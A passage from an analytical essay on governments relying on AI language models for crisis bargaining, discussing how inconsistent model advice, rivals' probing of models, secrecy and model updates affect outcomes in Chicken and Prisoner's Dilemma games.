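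An inconsistent adviser is not necessarily hard for a rival to bargain with, even though its advice is hard to predict. If a government follows a model that stands firm in 20% of cases, that risk is far more than enough to make yielding the rival's better choice in the first table for Chicken. The danger arises when both governments rely on such models. If each stands firm 20% of the time, independently of the other, they collide in 4% of crises, compared with 0.01% in the mixed equilibrium.

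League and Dawson argue that a state would gain an advantage by learning which models its rival uses and for what. The state could then run the same model thousands of times and estimate how often it recommends a threat. But the Granite results show that the state would need to know the language, wording and country in the prompt as well as the model family. A state that knew all this could easily exploit a model that always swerved, so a government has good reason to keep the details secret.

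Secrecy also makes honest signals harder to read. If a state suddenly makes a milder demand, its rival can't tell whether the leaders want to settle or the model happened to give a different answer. An update can also change the model's advice. Affonso found that over successive generations, the cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 50% to 1.5% for OpenAI's small models and rose from 8% to 57% for Google's Flash models. A rival that had studied the old version could badly misjudge the new one, and so could the government that had just installed it.
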